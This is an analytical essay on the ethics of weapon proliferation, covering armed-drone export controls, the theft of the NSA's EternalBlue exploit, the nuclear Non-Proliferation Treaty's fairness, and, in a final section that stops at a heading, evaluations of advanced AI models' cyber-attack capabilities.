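The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement among supplier states to limit exports of missiles and drones. Seven leading industrial democracies set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Under its guidelines, members should normally refuse to export any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over less capable ones. Each government applies the guidelines itself, and nobody can punish it for interpreting them loosely.

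The main American armed drone, the Reaper, is well above both limits. The United States supplied armed drones to Britain in 2007 but to almost nobody else for over a decade. In the 2010s it refused to sell them to Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies, which bought Chinese and later Turkish drones, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). China is not a member of the regime. Turkey is, but membership has not prevented it from selling drones above the threshold. Its popular Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, but Turkey also exports the larger Akinci, which can carry more than a tonne.

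*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines which countries obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Before 2011, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. Afterwards, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and get them. The paper attributes this change to China's arrival as a seller. *Kill Empowerment*, published by E-International Relations, argues that the control regime itself helped China enter the market.

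American policy then loosened in stages. In 2015 Obama allowed sales case by case, on condition that buyers obeyed international law and did not use the drones unlawfully against their own people. The next year dozens of countries signed an American declaration on responsible exports, but China, Russia and Israel did not. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) urged the government to treat drones more like ordinary aircraft and sell armed ones to close partners who accepted rules for their use. In 2020 the Trump administration reclassified drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour so that the presumption of refusal no longer applied to them. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review large drones much as it reviews fighter aircraft.

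### How far drones have spread

The number of states with large armed drones has grown quickly:

| Date | States | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| End of 2019 | About 21 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| May 2022 | 26, four of them doubtful | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK |
| 2026 | 54, several of them doubtful | Drone Wars UK |

The last two figures come from Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) and *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). The 2026 list includes Jordan, which has reportedly withdrawn its drones, and Somalia, where Turkish forces may be flying them. It leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves by flying into a target. Twenty-four of the countries have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

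Armed groups mostly use much smaller machines. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from 6 to 91, according to Vision of Humanity. Regional figures suggest that drone use has grown since then. Recorded drone attacks in Colombia rose from 1 in 2023 to 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before.

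Limits on Reaper exports barely affect non-State armed groups. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) found that fighters in Myanmar relied on commercial parts, open information and improvised workshops. Iran has supplied some armed groups in the Middle East directly. Except in such cases, the firms that make cameras, motors and hobby drones have more influence over the spread of drones to these groups than the United States, which invented the Predator.

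### Which fears about drones were justified

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, rejected both the view that armed drones would transform war and the view that they would change nothing. They expected the effects to depend on the setting:

| Setting | Expected effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on militants | Large | Militants seldom have good air defences |
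| War between states | Small | Drones of that time flew low and slowly, so defenders could shoot them down |
| Border crises | Possibly calming | Each side can watch for a surprise attack |
| Threats against other states | Small | A threat is weak if the drones can't get through |
| Control of a state's own people | Among the largest | A ruler needs fewer soldiers willing to fire on fellow citizens |
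| Attacks by armed groups | Large | Small drones are accurate and don't cost the attacker's life |

The first expectation has some statistical support. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, compared countries between 2001 and 2019 and found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. This is evidence against the view that every sale is harmful.

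Their judgment about war between states held up better for large drones than for small ones. Azerbaijan used armed drones quite effectively against Armenian tanks in 2020. Ukraine's TB2 drones struck advancing Russian forces in early 2022 but were rarely seen by that August, after Russia had shot down several. In July 2026 the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed to have brought down a Saudi Akinci drone, less than a year after the first Saudi air force crews finished training on the model.

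Cheap one-way drones have mattered far more. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired an estimated 4,000 of them in under six weeks, some costing as little as $7,000, according to RFE/RL's *From Iran To Ukraine*. Together with Iran's missiles and threats to shipping, the drones nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Defenders shot most of them down, but at that price Iran could afford the losses. Horowitz and his colleagues were not exactly wrong, since they had limited their claims to the drones of 2016 and warned that swarms and faster models might change their conclusion. But a government that had relied on that conclusion to set export policy for the next decade would have made a serious mistake.

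The warning about use at home looks sound, although much of the killing has taken place in civil wars. A Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival in December 2023. In Sudan, where both sides have foreign suppliers, drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that drones make such wars longer, deadlier and easier to start. A seller can foresee that kind of use from who is buying.

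### Whether one seller's restraint helps

American restraint did not keep large drones out of the Gulf. It also lost the United States some influence, because it can't attach conditions to drones that others sell. In one count of drones in Africa by Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States had supplied 247, only 29 of them after 2020, and China had supplied 587. BISI's *Turkey's Drone Industry* points out that Turkish exporters have lasting leverage over their buyers, who need a continuing supply of ammunition, spare parts and software.

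But influence over a buyer helps only if the seller is willing to use it. Saudi Arabia fought its air war in Yemen largely with American aircraft and bombs, and American influence did not stop it from hitting markets, hospitals and a funeral. Those who say the United States should have sold Reapers to keep its influence need to explain why drones would have given it more influence than the jets did.

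The substitutes were also worse for several years. Jordan bought six Chinese drones in 2016, was reportedly unhappy with them and put them up for sale. A 2019 US military report suggested that only one of Iraq's Chinese drones still worked. American refusals therefore seem to have delayed the spread of good drones by a few years, even where countries could still buy worse ones in the meantime. That benefit ended when Turkey began selling reliable drones.

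Several sellers acting together could achieve more. IISS (2026), a London research institute, reports that smaller Middle Eastern states still depend on foreign suppliers, particularly for large drones. If China, Turkey, Israel and the United States all refused a buyer, it would probably have to do without for some time. That would take an agreement, which the United States could have reached more easily when there were fewer sellers. Its best opportunity was before about 2014, but it was then using drones heavily itself and had little wish to discuss limits.

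A single seller still has a reason to refuse a government that is likely to misuse the weapon. By refusing, it avoids contributing to the crime. Christensen's warning also applies, since an exporter rarely knows enough to say that its sale makes no difference. For buyers with better records, selling on clear conditions may do more good than leaving them to a supplier that sets none. Davis and colleagues found the American conditions too general. Stricter ones would help only if the United States cut off parts and ammunition when a buyer broke them.

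### The theft of EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, had an exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue. An exploit is software that uses a flaw in another program, usually to get into a computer or take control of it. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Some of its staff had thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, but the exploit produced too much valuable intelligence to give up.

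In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA and offering them for sale. No court has established who the group were or how they got the tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised that one of them, an exploit called EternalBlue, was at risk, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, when many organisations had not yet installed the patch.

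On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom. Europol, the European police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and the Department of Health later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

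NotPetya followed on 27 June, when Russian military intelligence released it through Ukrainian accounting software. It destroyed data on computers in Ukraine and far beyond. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. In 2018 Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* an official estimate of more than $10 billion worldwide. Company figures like Maersk's are more reliable than either global total, because nobody surveyed most of the victims and the totals depend heavily on what counts as a loss.

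There is unusually good evidence that WannaCry would have done much less harm without the theft. The security company Symantec found that an almost identical earlier version, which lacked EternalBlue, had infected only a small number of organisations that spring. The NSA's exploit allowed a minor criminal program to spread worldwide. It is less clear how much of NotPetya's harm depended on the theft, because NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords and could reach computers that had Microsoft's fix.

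The NSA's share of the blame is smaller because others chose to carry out the attacks and many victims had neglected to install an available patch. But an agency that collects flaws in widely used software can expect enemies to try to steal them and many users to be slow to install patches. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The comparison is apt, except that a thief who copies software leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice.

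### When use gives the weapon away

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, probably disabling about 1,000 of them. Journalists and researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted to it. It also spread well beyond the plant, and in June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found it. Within months, experts around the world had analyzed it and published much of what they learned.

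Better guarding would not have prevented this, because the attackers had to put the program on their enemy's computers. In deciding to attack, they risked exposing it, just as an air force risks its secrets when it flies a stealth aircraft over hostile ground. Criminals reused one of the software flaws that Stuxnet exploited, and Kaspersky, a Russian security company, was still finding large numbers of attacks on it in 2016. Nobody is known to have copied the code to sabotage centrifuges again, as it had been written for a particular plant. Stuxnet's wider influence probably came from showing that software could destroy machinery.

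A state may lose its exploits when it uses them, even if it protects them perfectly from theft. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers leaked stolen tools from the same collection. Symantec suspected that the group had captured the tools during an American attack and built its own copies.

### Whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

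Unlike the owner of a bomb, the holder of an exploit can eventually make it useless to rivals, criminals and itself by telling the software's maker about the flaw, who can then repair it. The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from about 2010, to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The White House published the rules for that process in November 2017, after the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks.

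Under those rules, an agency that finds or acquires an unknown flaw submits it for review. Other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from departments such as Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security then tries to agree on whether to keep the flaw secret, and votes if it can't. Its members consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find or acquire the flaw, and how valuable it is for spying or military operations. An agency that loses can appeal. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it normally reviews the decision each year.

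The chance that someone else will find a flaw is hard to estimate. In 2017 researchers at RAND put it at about 6 percent a year for one collection of exploits, while a Harvard team studying other software put it at 15 to 20 percent. If the chance stays constant, the difference adds up over five years, roughly the time for which the NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue:

| Yearly chance that others find the flaw | Chance over five years |
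|---|---|
| 6% | 27% |
| 15% | 56% |
| 20% | 67% |

These figures leave out theft, which adds to the risk and does not depend on how hard the flaw is to find. An agency that has recently lost a large collection of tools should presumably put the chance of theft well above zero.

The process requires officials to weigh future harm and lets them change their decision because of it, as the present-duty view demands. Its weakness is that outsiders can check very little. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept. The rules also allow exceptions, including for flaws covered by confidentiality agreements with the companies or foreign partners that supplied them.

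That exception matters because contractors now build many of these tools. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at Trenchant, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of its hacking tools. Trenchant, an exploit-making division of the American defence company L3Harris, had meant them for the American government and selected allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. Prosecutors put the company's losses at $35 million.

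In March 2026 Google reported that a powerful set of iPhone exploits, Coruna, had passed from a surveillance company's customer to a suspected Russian spying group and then to criminals operating from China. Google did not name Coruna's original maker, but *TechCrunch* reported, citing former employees, that Trenchant had built at least part of it. Whether or not that is correct, a government that buys exploits needs to guard its suppliers as carefully as its own offices.

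### Which duty is strongest

The case for a duty is stronger when the first holder has more control over what happens and when its conduct can be more clearly connected to later harm:

| Duty | Control | Connection to later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the weapon | Considerable, but a skilled thief may defeat good security | Clear when attackers reuse a stolen weapon |
| Sell with care | Complete over its own sales, slight over other sellers | Clear for weapons it sold, weak for those it refused to sell |
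| Set a good precedent | Complete over its own conduct, slight over what others make of it | Usually weak, stronger for allies and for its own later governments |

A state's first duty is to guard the weapon. It has even more control over exports, because it can refuse a sale, but the buyer may then go to Turkey. North Korea, by contrast, had no obvious other supplier of EternalBlue in May 2017, and the earlier version of WannaCry shows how little the program could do without that exploit. Good custody also rarely conflicts with national security. Deciding whether to disclose a flaw that is still useful is harder, because disclosure protects everyone, including the state's enemies.

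Care over sales comes next, and how much it matters depends largely on the buyer and on who else is selling. Before China and Turkey entered the market, an American refusal to sell could keep a country from getting a good armed drone for years. Today a refusal mostly determines whether the United States is the seller.

Precedent ranks last because other governments have many motives of their own. But a state can usually explain its legal limits and keep to them without giving up the weapon, so even a modest effect on other governments is a reason to do both.

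## May one state keep a decisive weapon and deny it to others?

A state that guards its weapon well and sells it to nobody also keeps its advantage over everyone else. To a country without the weapon, a duty to prevent its spread can therefore look like self-interest. After India's nuclear tests of 1998 its defence minister, George Fernandes, conceded that an atomic bomb was morally unacceptable, but asked why "the five nations that have nuclear weapons" should tell Indians how to behave. The political scientist Gary Bass quotes him in *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020), along with similar complaints from China, Turkey and Iran. Their fairness objection can be put like this:

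1. A state that wants to deny a dangerous weapon to others needs to point to a relevant difference between itself and them.
2. Getting the weapon first is not a relevant difference.
3. So the holder must find some other difference, or accept for itself the limits it wants for others.

Defenders of unequal possession mostly look for that difference in how the holder behaves, in its form of government, or in what would happen if more states had the weapon.

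### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most states have accepted unequal possession of nuclear weapons, on certain terms, in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The main terms are:

- The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone.
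- All other members give up nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check that they do not divert material from civilian plants.
- Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
- Under Article VI, every member must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

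Nobody can measure good faith the way inspectors measure uranium, and Article VI sets no deadline and no number of warheads. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that members must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, though it could not enforce this. At the treaty's review conference in 2000, countries without the bomb tried to make the promise more precise. Doyle (2015), in *Moral and Political Necessities for Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the thirteen steps that the five holders accepted there, including a ban on all nuclear tests and an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Another step was to strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left two years later.

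The holders can answer that they have made deep cuts. Some estimates put the world's stock of warheads at its Cold War peak at 50,000, and others at about 70,000. By January 2025 it had fallen to 12,241, according to a Swedish research institute cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the United States and Russia still had about 90 percent of those warheads, and the treaty requires negotiations as well as cuts. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* says that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit their arsenals. While that remains true, it is hard to rebut the paper's other charge, that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

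The five nuclear-armed members' failure to keep their side of the bargain does not by itself release the other members from theirs, because the states without the bomb also made their promises to one another. Brazil's restraint protects Argentina, and an Iranian bomb would put Saudi Arabia in more danger whatever Washington did with its own warheads. A country that built a bomb in protest against the five would mostly endanger its neighbours.

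### Whether one state's bomb entitles others to one

Some politicians have taken the demand for equal treatment as far as supporting the spread of nuclear know-how or weapons to other states. At the Cabinet meeting of 21 September 1945, Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, was "completely, everlastingly and wholeheartedly in favor" of giving atomic know-how to the Russians. Soon after testing its first bomb in 1964, China offered to help Indonesia get nuclear weapons. Mao Zedong told an Indonesian delegation that two big countries wanted a monopoly and that China would not listen to them.

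Bass thinks such claims deserve an answer as moral claims, partly because ignoring them confirms the suspicion that powerful countries are arrogant. He has five replies to the argument that if one country may have the bomb, others may too:

- If having the bomb is wrong, it does not become right because someone else has done it.
- Decent societies restrict dangerous things, such as flamethrowers and morphine.
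- People who break a rule do not thereby abolish it.
- A country may be worse off with the bomb. If the superpowers had destroyed each other in 1962, nobody would have envied them.
- The remedy for an unjust world order is fairer treatment of poor countries, and more bombs would not provide that.

The comparison with morphine is the weakest of these. A doctor may prescribe morphine because a public body has examined her and can take away her licence, whereas the five nuclear states qualified, without any examination, by setting off a bomb before a certain date. The first reply also applies to states that already have the bomb, since they are doing wrong if having it is wrong. Bass accepts this, and argues that the old nuclear states are obliged to move towards disarmament for many of the same reasons that count against new ones.

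Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, argues in an essay for the Hudson Institute that fairness matters little in deciding who may have nuclear weapons. The Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire, an early incendiary weapon, from their rivals, and as far as he knows nobody called that unjust. Nuclear weapons, unlike Greek fire, could destroy civilisation, and Ford thinks this makes the fairness of their distribution a minor matter. He calls an unequal arrangement that prevents nuclear war "a perfectly good solution" and says that letting more countries have the bomb would make the world fairer but more dangerous. He also points out that some critics call nuclear weapons useless while complaining that it is unfair to be without them.

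Ford is right that fairness alone can't justify spreading a weapon that might kill millions of people. But he defends the unequal system by its results, so he has to count all of them, including the resentment that he grants will go on affecting diplomacy. If that resentment makes some governments less willing to admit inspectors or enforce sanctions, it raises the risk of war. His argument also defends inequality in general rather than any particular arsenal, so it might justify a few hundred American warheads and still count against several thousand.

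### Conditions for keeping a bomb

In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) the political scientist Joseph Nye, who had run non-proliferation policy under President Carter, argued that a state could justifiably keep nuclear weapons if it met conditions on its motives, its means and the consequences. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, reduced them to five maxims:

| Concerns | Maxim |
|---|---|
| Motive | Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one |
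| Means | Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons |
| Means | Minimise harm to innocent people |
| Consequences | Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term |
| Consequences | Try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time |

The maxims can conflict. Nye describes a "usability paradox", in which nuclear weapons deter nobody unless they might be used, but making them easier to use makes a catastrophe more likely. Small weapons might kill fewer civilians but also tempt a government to treat them as ordinary ones. Nye allows a nuclear state to protect its allies because this helps to stop them from building their own bombs. He would have liked the United States to promise in the 1990s never to use nuclear weapons first, but by 2023 he thought any such change had to depend on how the allies would react.

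Nye's maxims answer the fairness objection in principle because they apply to every state with nuclear weapons, and a new nuclear state could meet them even where an old one fails. In practice, each government judges itself, and it is hard to think of one that would admit to failing.

Bass sets a stricter test for acquiring the bomb. The least bad new nuclear state would need it for defence against a radical enemy and would have tried every reasonable alternative. It would answer to its own people and would not use the weapon for blackmail or help it spread. It would work to settle its conflicts so that it could disarm quickly. Bass thinks the existing nuclear states often fall short of this standard.

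Many people also think democracies are safer owners of nuclear weapons. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* that liberal societies need to keep some of these weapons as long as aggressive "outlaw states" exist. Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, objects that Rawls overlooked what the weapons do to democracy itself. A long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive, so one person has to decide how to respond without consulting the legislature or the voters. Bass (2020), in *Proliferated Nuclear Ethics*, shares this worry. He thinks it sensible to fear an unchecked dictator, but writes that Donald Trump or Narendra Modi could be almost as unchecked with these weapons as Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping.

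The form of government probably matters more for decisions that take months and involve many officials, such as whether to sell nuclear technology, but even there the record is mixed. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but democratic France helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona.

### Standing to object

In his 2013 article, Doyle calls it "legally, politically, and ethically disturbing" that the United States, Britain and France work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons while neglecting disarmament. He finds it hard to see why hostile states are irrational to want a weapon that these democracies rely on. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, made a similar point in practical terms in 2026. According to Inter Press Service, she said it was "simply wrong" for nuclear states to assume that others would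 keep their promises regardless.

One could go further than either of them and argue that a nuclear-armed state that ignores Article VI has lost its standing to object when others want the bomb. In a 2006 essay on who may condemn terrorists, the philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that people may be in no position to condemn an act if they have done the same thing or helped to cause it, even if the condemnation is true. For example, a chain-smoker who tells his daughter not to smoke is a hypocrite even though his advice is correct.

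A state that keeps a decisive weapon and neglects its own treaty duties mainly loses its claim to enforce the rules. It can't easily justify sanctions or air strikes by citing a treaty that it treats as optional for itself. Other states keep their standing to oppose the weapon. South Africa, for example, built six atomic bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, so it can oppose nuclear weapons without hypocrisy.

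This need not mean that the holders should disarm at once. In his 2015 article, Doyle argues that it would be irresponsible to carry out the thirteen steps before rivals had dealt with their mistrust, because doing so could restart proliferation among the great powers. On that view, a holder must work seriously to create the conditions for disarmament. But a government can always say that those conditions have not arrived, so outsiders have to judge it by whether it is trying to create them.

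### Whether more nuclear states could make the world safer

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was more to be welcomed than feared. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall 2007) sets out the reasoning before attacking it. A government may start a conventional war without being sure of winning, but it can be sure of losing if the other side can destroy its cities. Fear of retaliation is enough to deter it, even if it does not expect retaliation. A state with enough bombs to retaliate also has no need to match its rival's arsenal or seize territory for protection, so nuclear weapons should calm arms races as well as prevent wars.

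Ukraine is the best recent example for this view. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer urged Ukraine to keep the Soviet warheads on its territory. It gave up the last of them in 1996, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to launch those weapons, and keeping them would have been expensive and risky, but it is hard to deny that a working deterrent could have helped.

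Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, debated Waltz in their joint book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). He mainly replied that armed forces control the weapons, and that large organisations do not behave like a single careful person. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger. They follow routines that suit their service, and they hide mistakes. Complicated systems also fail in ways nobody planned for. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

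India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz could argue that fear of the bomb kept the war small, and Sagan that Pakistani generals started it because they thought the bomb would protect them from a large response. Both explanations are plausible, and the second gives a reason to doubt that new nuclear states will behave cautiously.

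Rendall's own objection is that nuclear weapons give most of the safety to people living now and leave some later generation to suffer the war. Suppose Waltz is right that these weapons make war very unlikely in any given year. Even at a constant yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of a nuclear war passes 50 percent after sixty-nine years. Rendall concludes that states without the bomb have no justification for getting it, even if it would protect them for a while, and that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads each.

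Nye thinks this kind of sum is misleading because each year's risk depends on what people learned earlier. Kennedy and Khrushchev were more careful in 1963 because of what had nearly happened in 1962. The disagreement is about whether the risk keeps falling, and it makes a great difference:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance within 100 years | Chance of it ever happening |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
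| Starts at 1% and halves every 50 years | 42% | 52% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 10 years | 14% | 14% |

More nuclear states would make it harder to steadily reduce the risk of nuclear war. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that might fight each other, and twenty form 190. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but each new nuclear state needs time to learn what the superpowers learned from the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Waltz's argument therefore seems better at explaining why a threatened state wants the bomb than at showing that everyone else should welcome it.

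### When a monopoly would be worse than a rivalry

Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, began giving the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb in late 1944. In a statement published in 1997, he said he had feared an American monopoly, especially if a depression after the war made the United States aggressive. He admitted he had been immature and far too sure of himself, but he was not ashamed of what he had done. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

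For Hall to have been right, four things would have had to be true:

1. The monopolist would probably have used the weapon, or the threat of it, to do great harm.
2. A rival with the same weapon would have restrained the monopolist without doing similar harm itself.
3. The danger of war or accident between the two would have been smaller than the danger from one.
4. Nothing else, such as elections or international control, would have restrained the monopolist as well.

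The third condition is hard to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monopolist has a 2 percent chance each year of using the weapon and killing a million people, while a war between two holders would kill 50 million. The monopoly would kill an expected 20,000 people a year. Rivalry would cause fewer expected deaths only if the yearly chance of war were below 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. This comparison leaves out what a monopolist could do by threats alone. If it could dominate other countries permanently, many people would accept a much higher risk of war to prevent that.

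The United States used two bombs when no other country could reply in kind, which supports Hall's first condition. But it used none in its next four years of monopoly, even when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948. It had only about fifty bombs at the time, which partly explains its restraint. The second condition looks doubtful, since some historians think the Soviet bomb made Stalin readier to approve North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Kennedy put the risk of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two. Hall was probably wrong, though he deserves neither credit nor blame for the whole Cold War, because espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by only a year or two.

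Hall's reasoning would look much better if Nazi Germany had held the monopoly. Few people would then have condemned a German physicist who gave the plans to Britain. A duty to prevent spread therefore can't be absolute, and its strength depends partly on who has the weapon and what they do with it. A monopolist that wants others to accept its position can make Hall's first condition less plausible by accepting limits on its own actions.

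### The treaty in 2026

The United States and Russia have recently moved away from limiting their own arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, its expiry left the two countries without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported no formal American answer.

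The NPT's review conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Negotiators had also dropped a call for Washington and Moscow to start talks on replacing New START. The final draft thus named a state without nuclear weapons but made no comparable demand of the two states with the most. Iran's own record weakens its case, since the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation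 on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the reviews.

The declaration from the 19 November meeting of Xi, Putin and Trump in Shenzhen clearly illustrates the fairness objection to the NPT. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but no cuts or limits of their own. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

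China uses that objection against the United States and Russia. According to *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European think tank ECFR, Beijing has long refused nuclear arms control with Washington because its own arsenal is much smaller, and it says the two largest holders have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. ECFR suggests starting with notice of missile launches, which Russia already exchanges with both China and the United States. Later, all three might voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay under that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it could accept the same limit as the others without giving anything up.

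### Limits on the holder

Fairness limits what a state with the bomb may do to stop others from getting one, though it gives no state a right to the bomb. A holder may keep its plans secret or refuse to sell them without anyone's permission. It needs a much stronger justification to inspect, punish or attack other countries that develop the same weapon. If its reason is that the weapon endangers everyone, that reason applies to its own arsenal too.

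Countries that give up the weapon lose a form of protection, so the state that keeps it owes them something in return. It can meet part of this obligation without a rival's agreement, by promising not to threaten countries that have no such weapon, ending its tests, and keeping no more weapons than it needs to deter an attack. Deeper cuts can depend on what its rivals do because, as Nye warns, disarming unilaterally could embolden an aggressor.

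Article VI also has the same timing problem as the Baruch Plan, which put American disarmament last. A state that has a decisive weapon and wants others to give it up now should accept some limits on itself at the same time, with inspectors checking both sides. Otherwise it is asking weaker states for more trust than it is willing to give.

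## How advanced AI capabilities reach rivals and non-state actors

The core of an advanced AI system is a computer file, which inspectors cannot count or weigh as they do warheads and uranium. Developers make an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust billions of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computers can run the model. Private companies build the leading models, mainly for customers who write software and handle documents. American firms are ahead, with Chinese firms some months behind. The same models are becoming useful to soldiers, spies and criminals, and they spread through some channels that earlier weapons did not have.

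### Which abilities matter militarily

The best evidence concerns cyber attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network of about 20 computers called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

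These networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the models started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems.

OpenAI made a much stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had put at that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the rating obliged it to strengthen its safeguards before release, which gave it some reason not to exaggerate.

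The evidence on biological design is weaker, because a model that is good at answering questions about viruses may still be little help in a laboratory. Armed forces already use AI for targeting and command. The American Maven system combines satellite images and other data to help staff choose targets, and NATO bought a version in 2025.

None of these AI capabilities has yet proved to be a decisive military technology. Cyber attack is probably the closest, and researchers have measured its spread better than that of the others.

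### Independent catch-up

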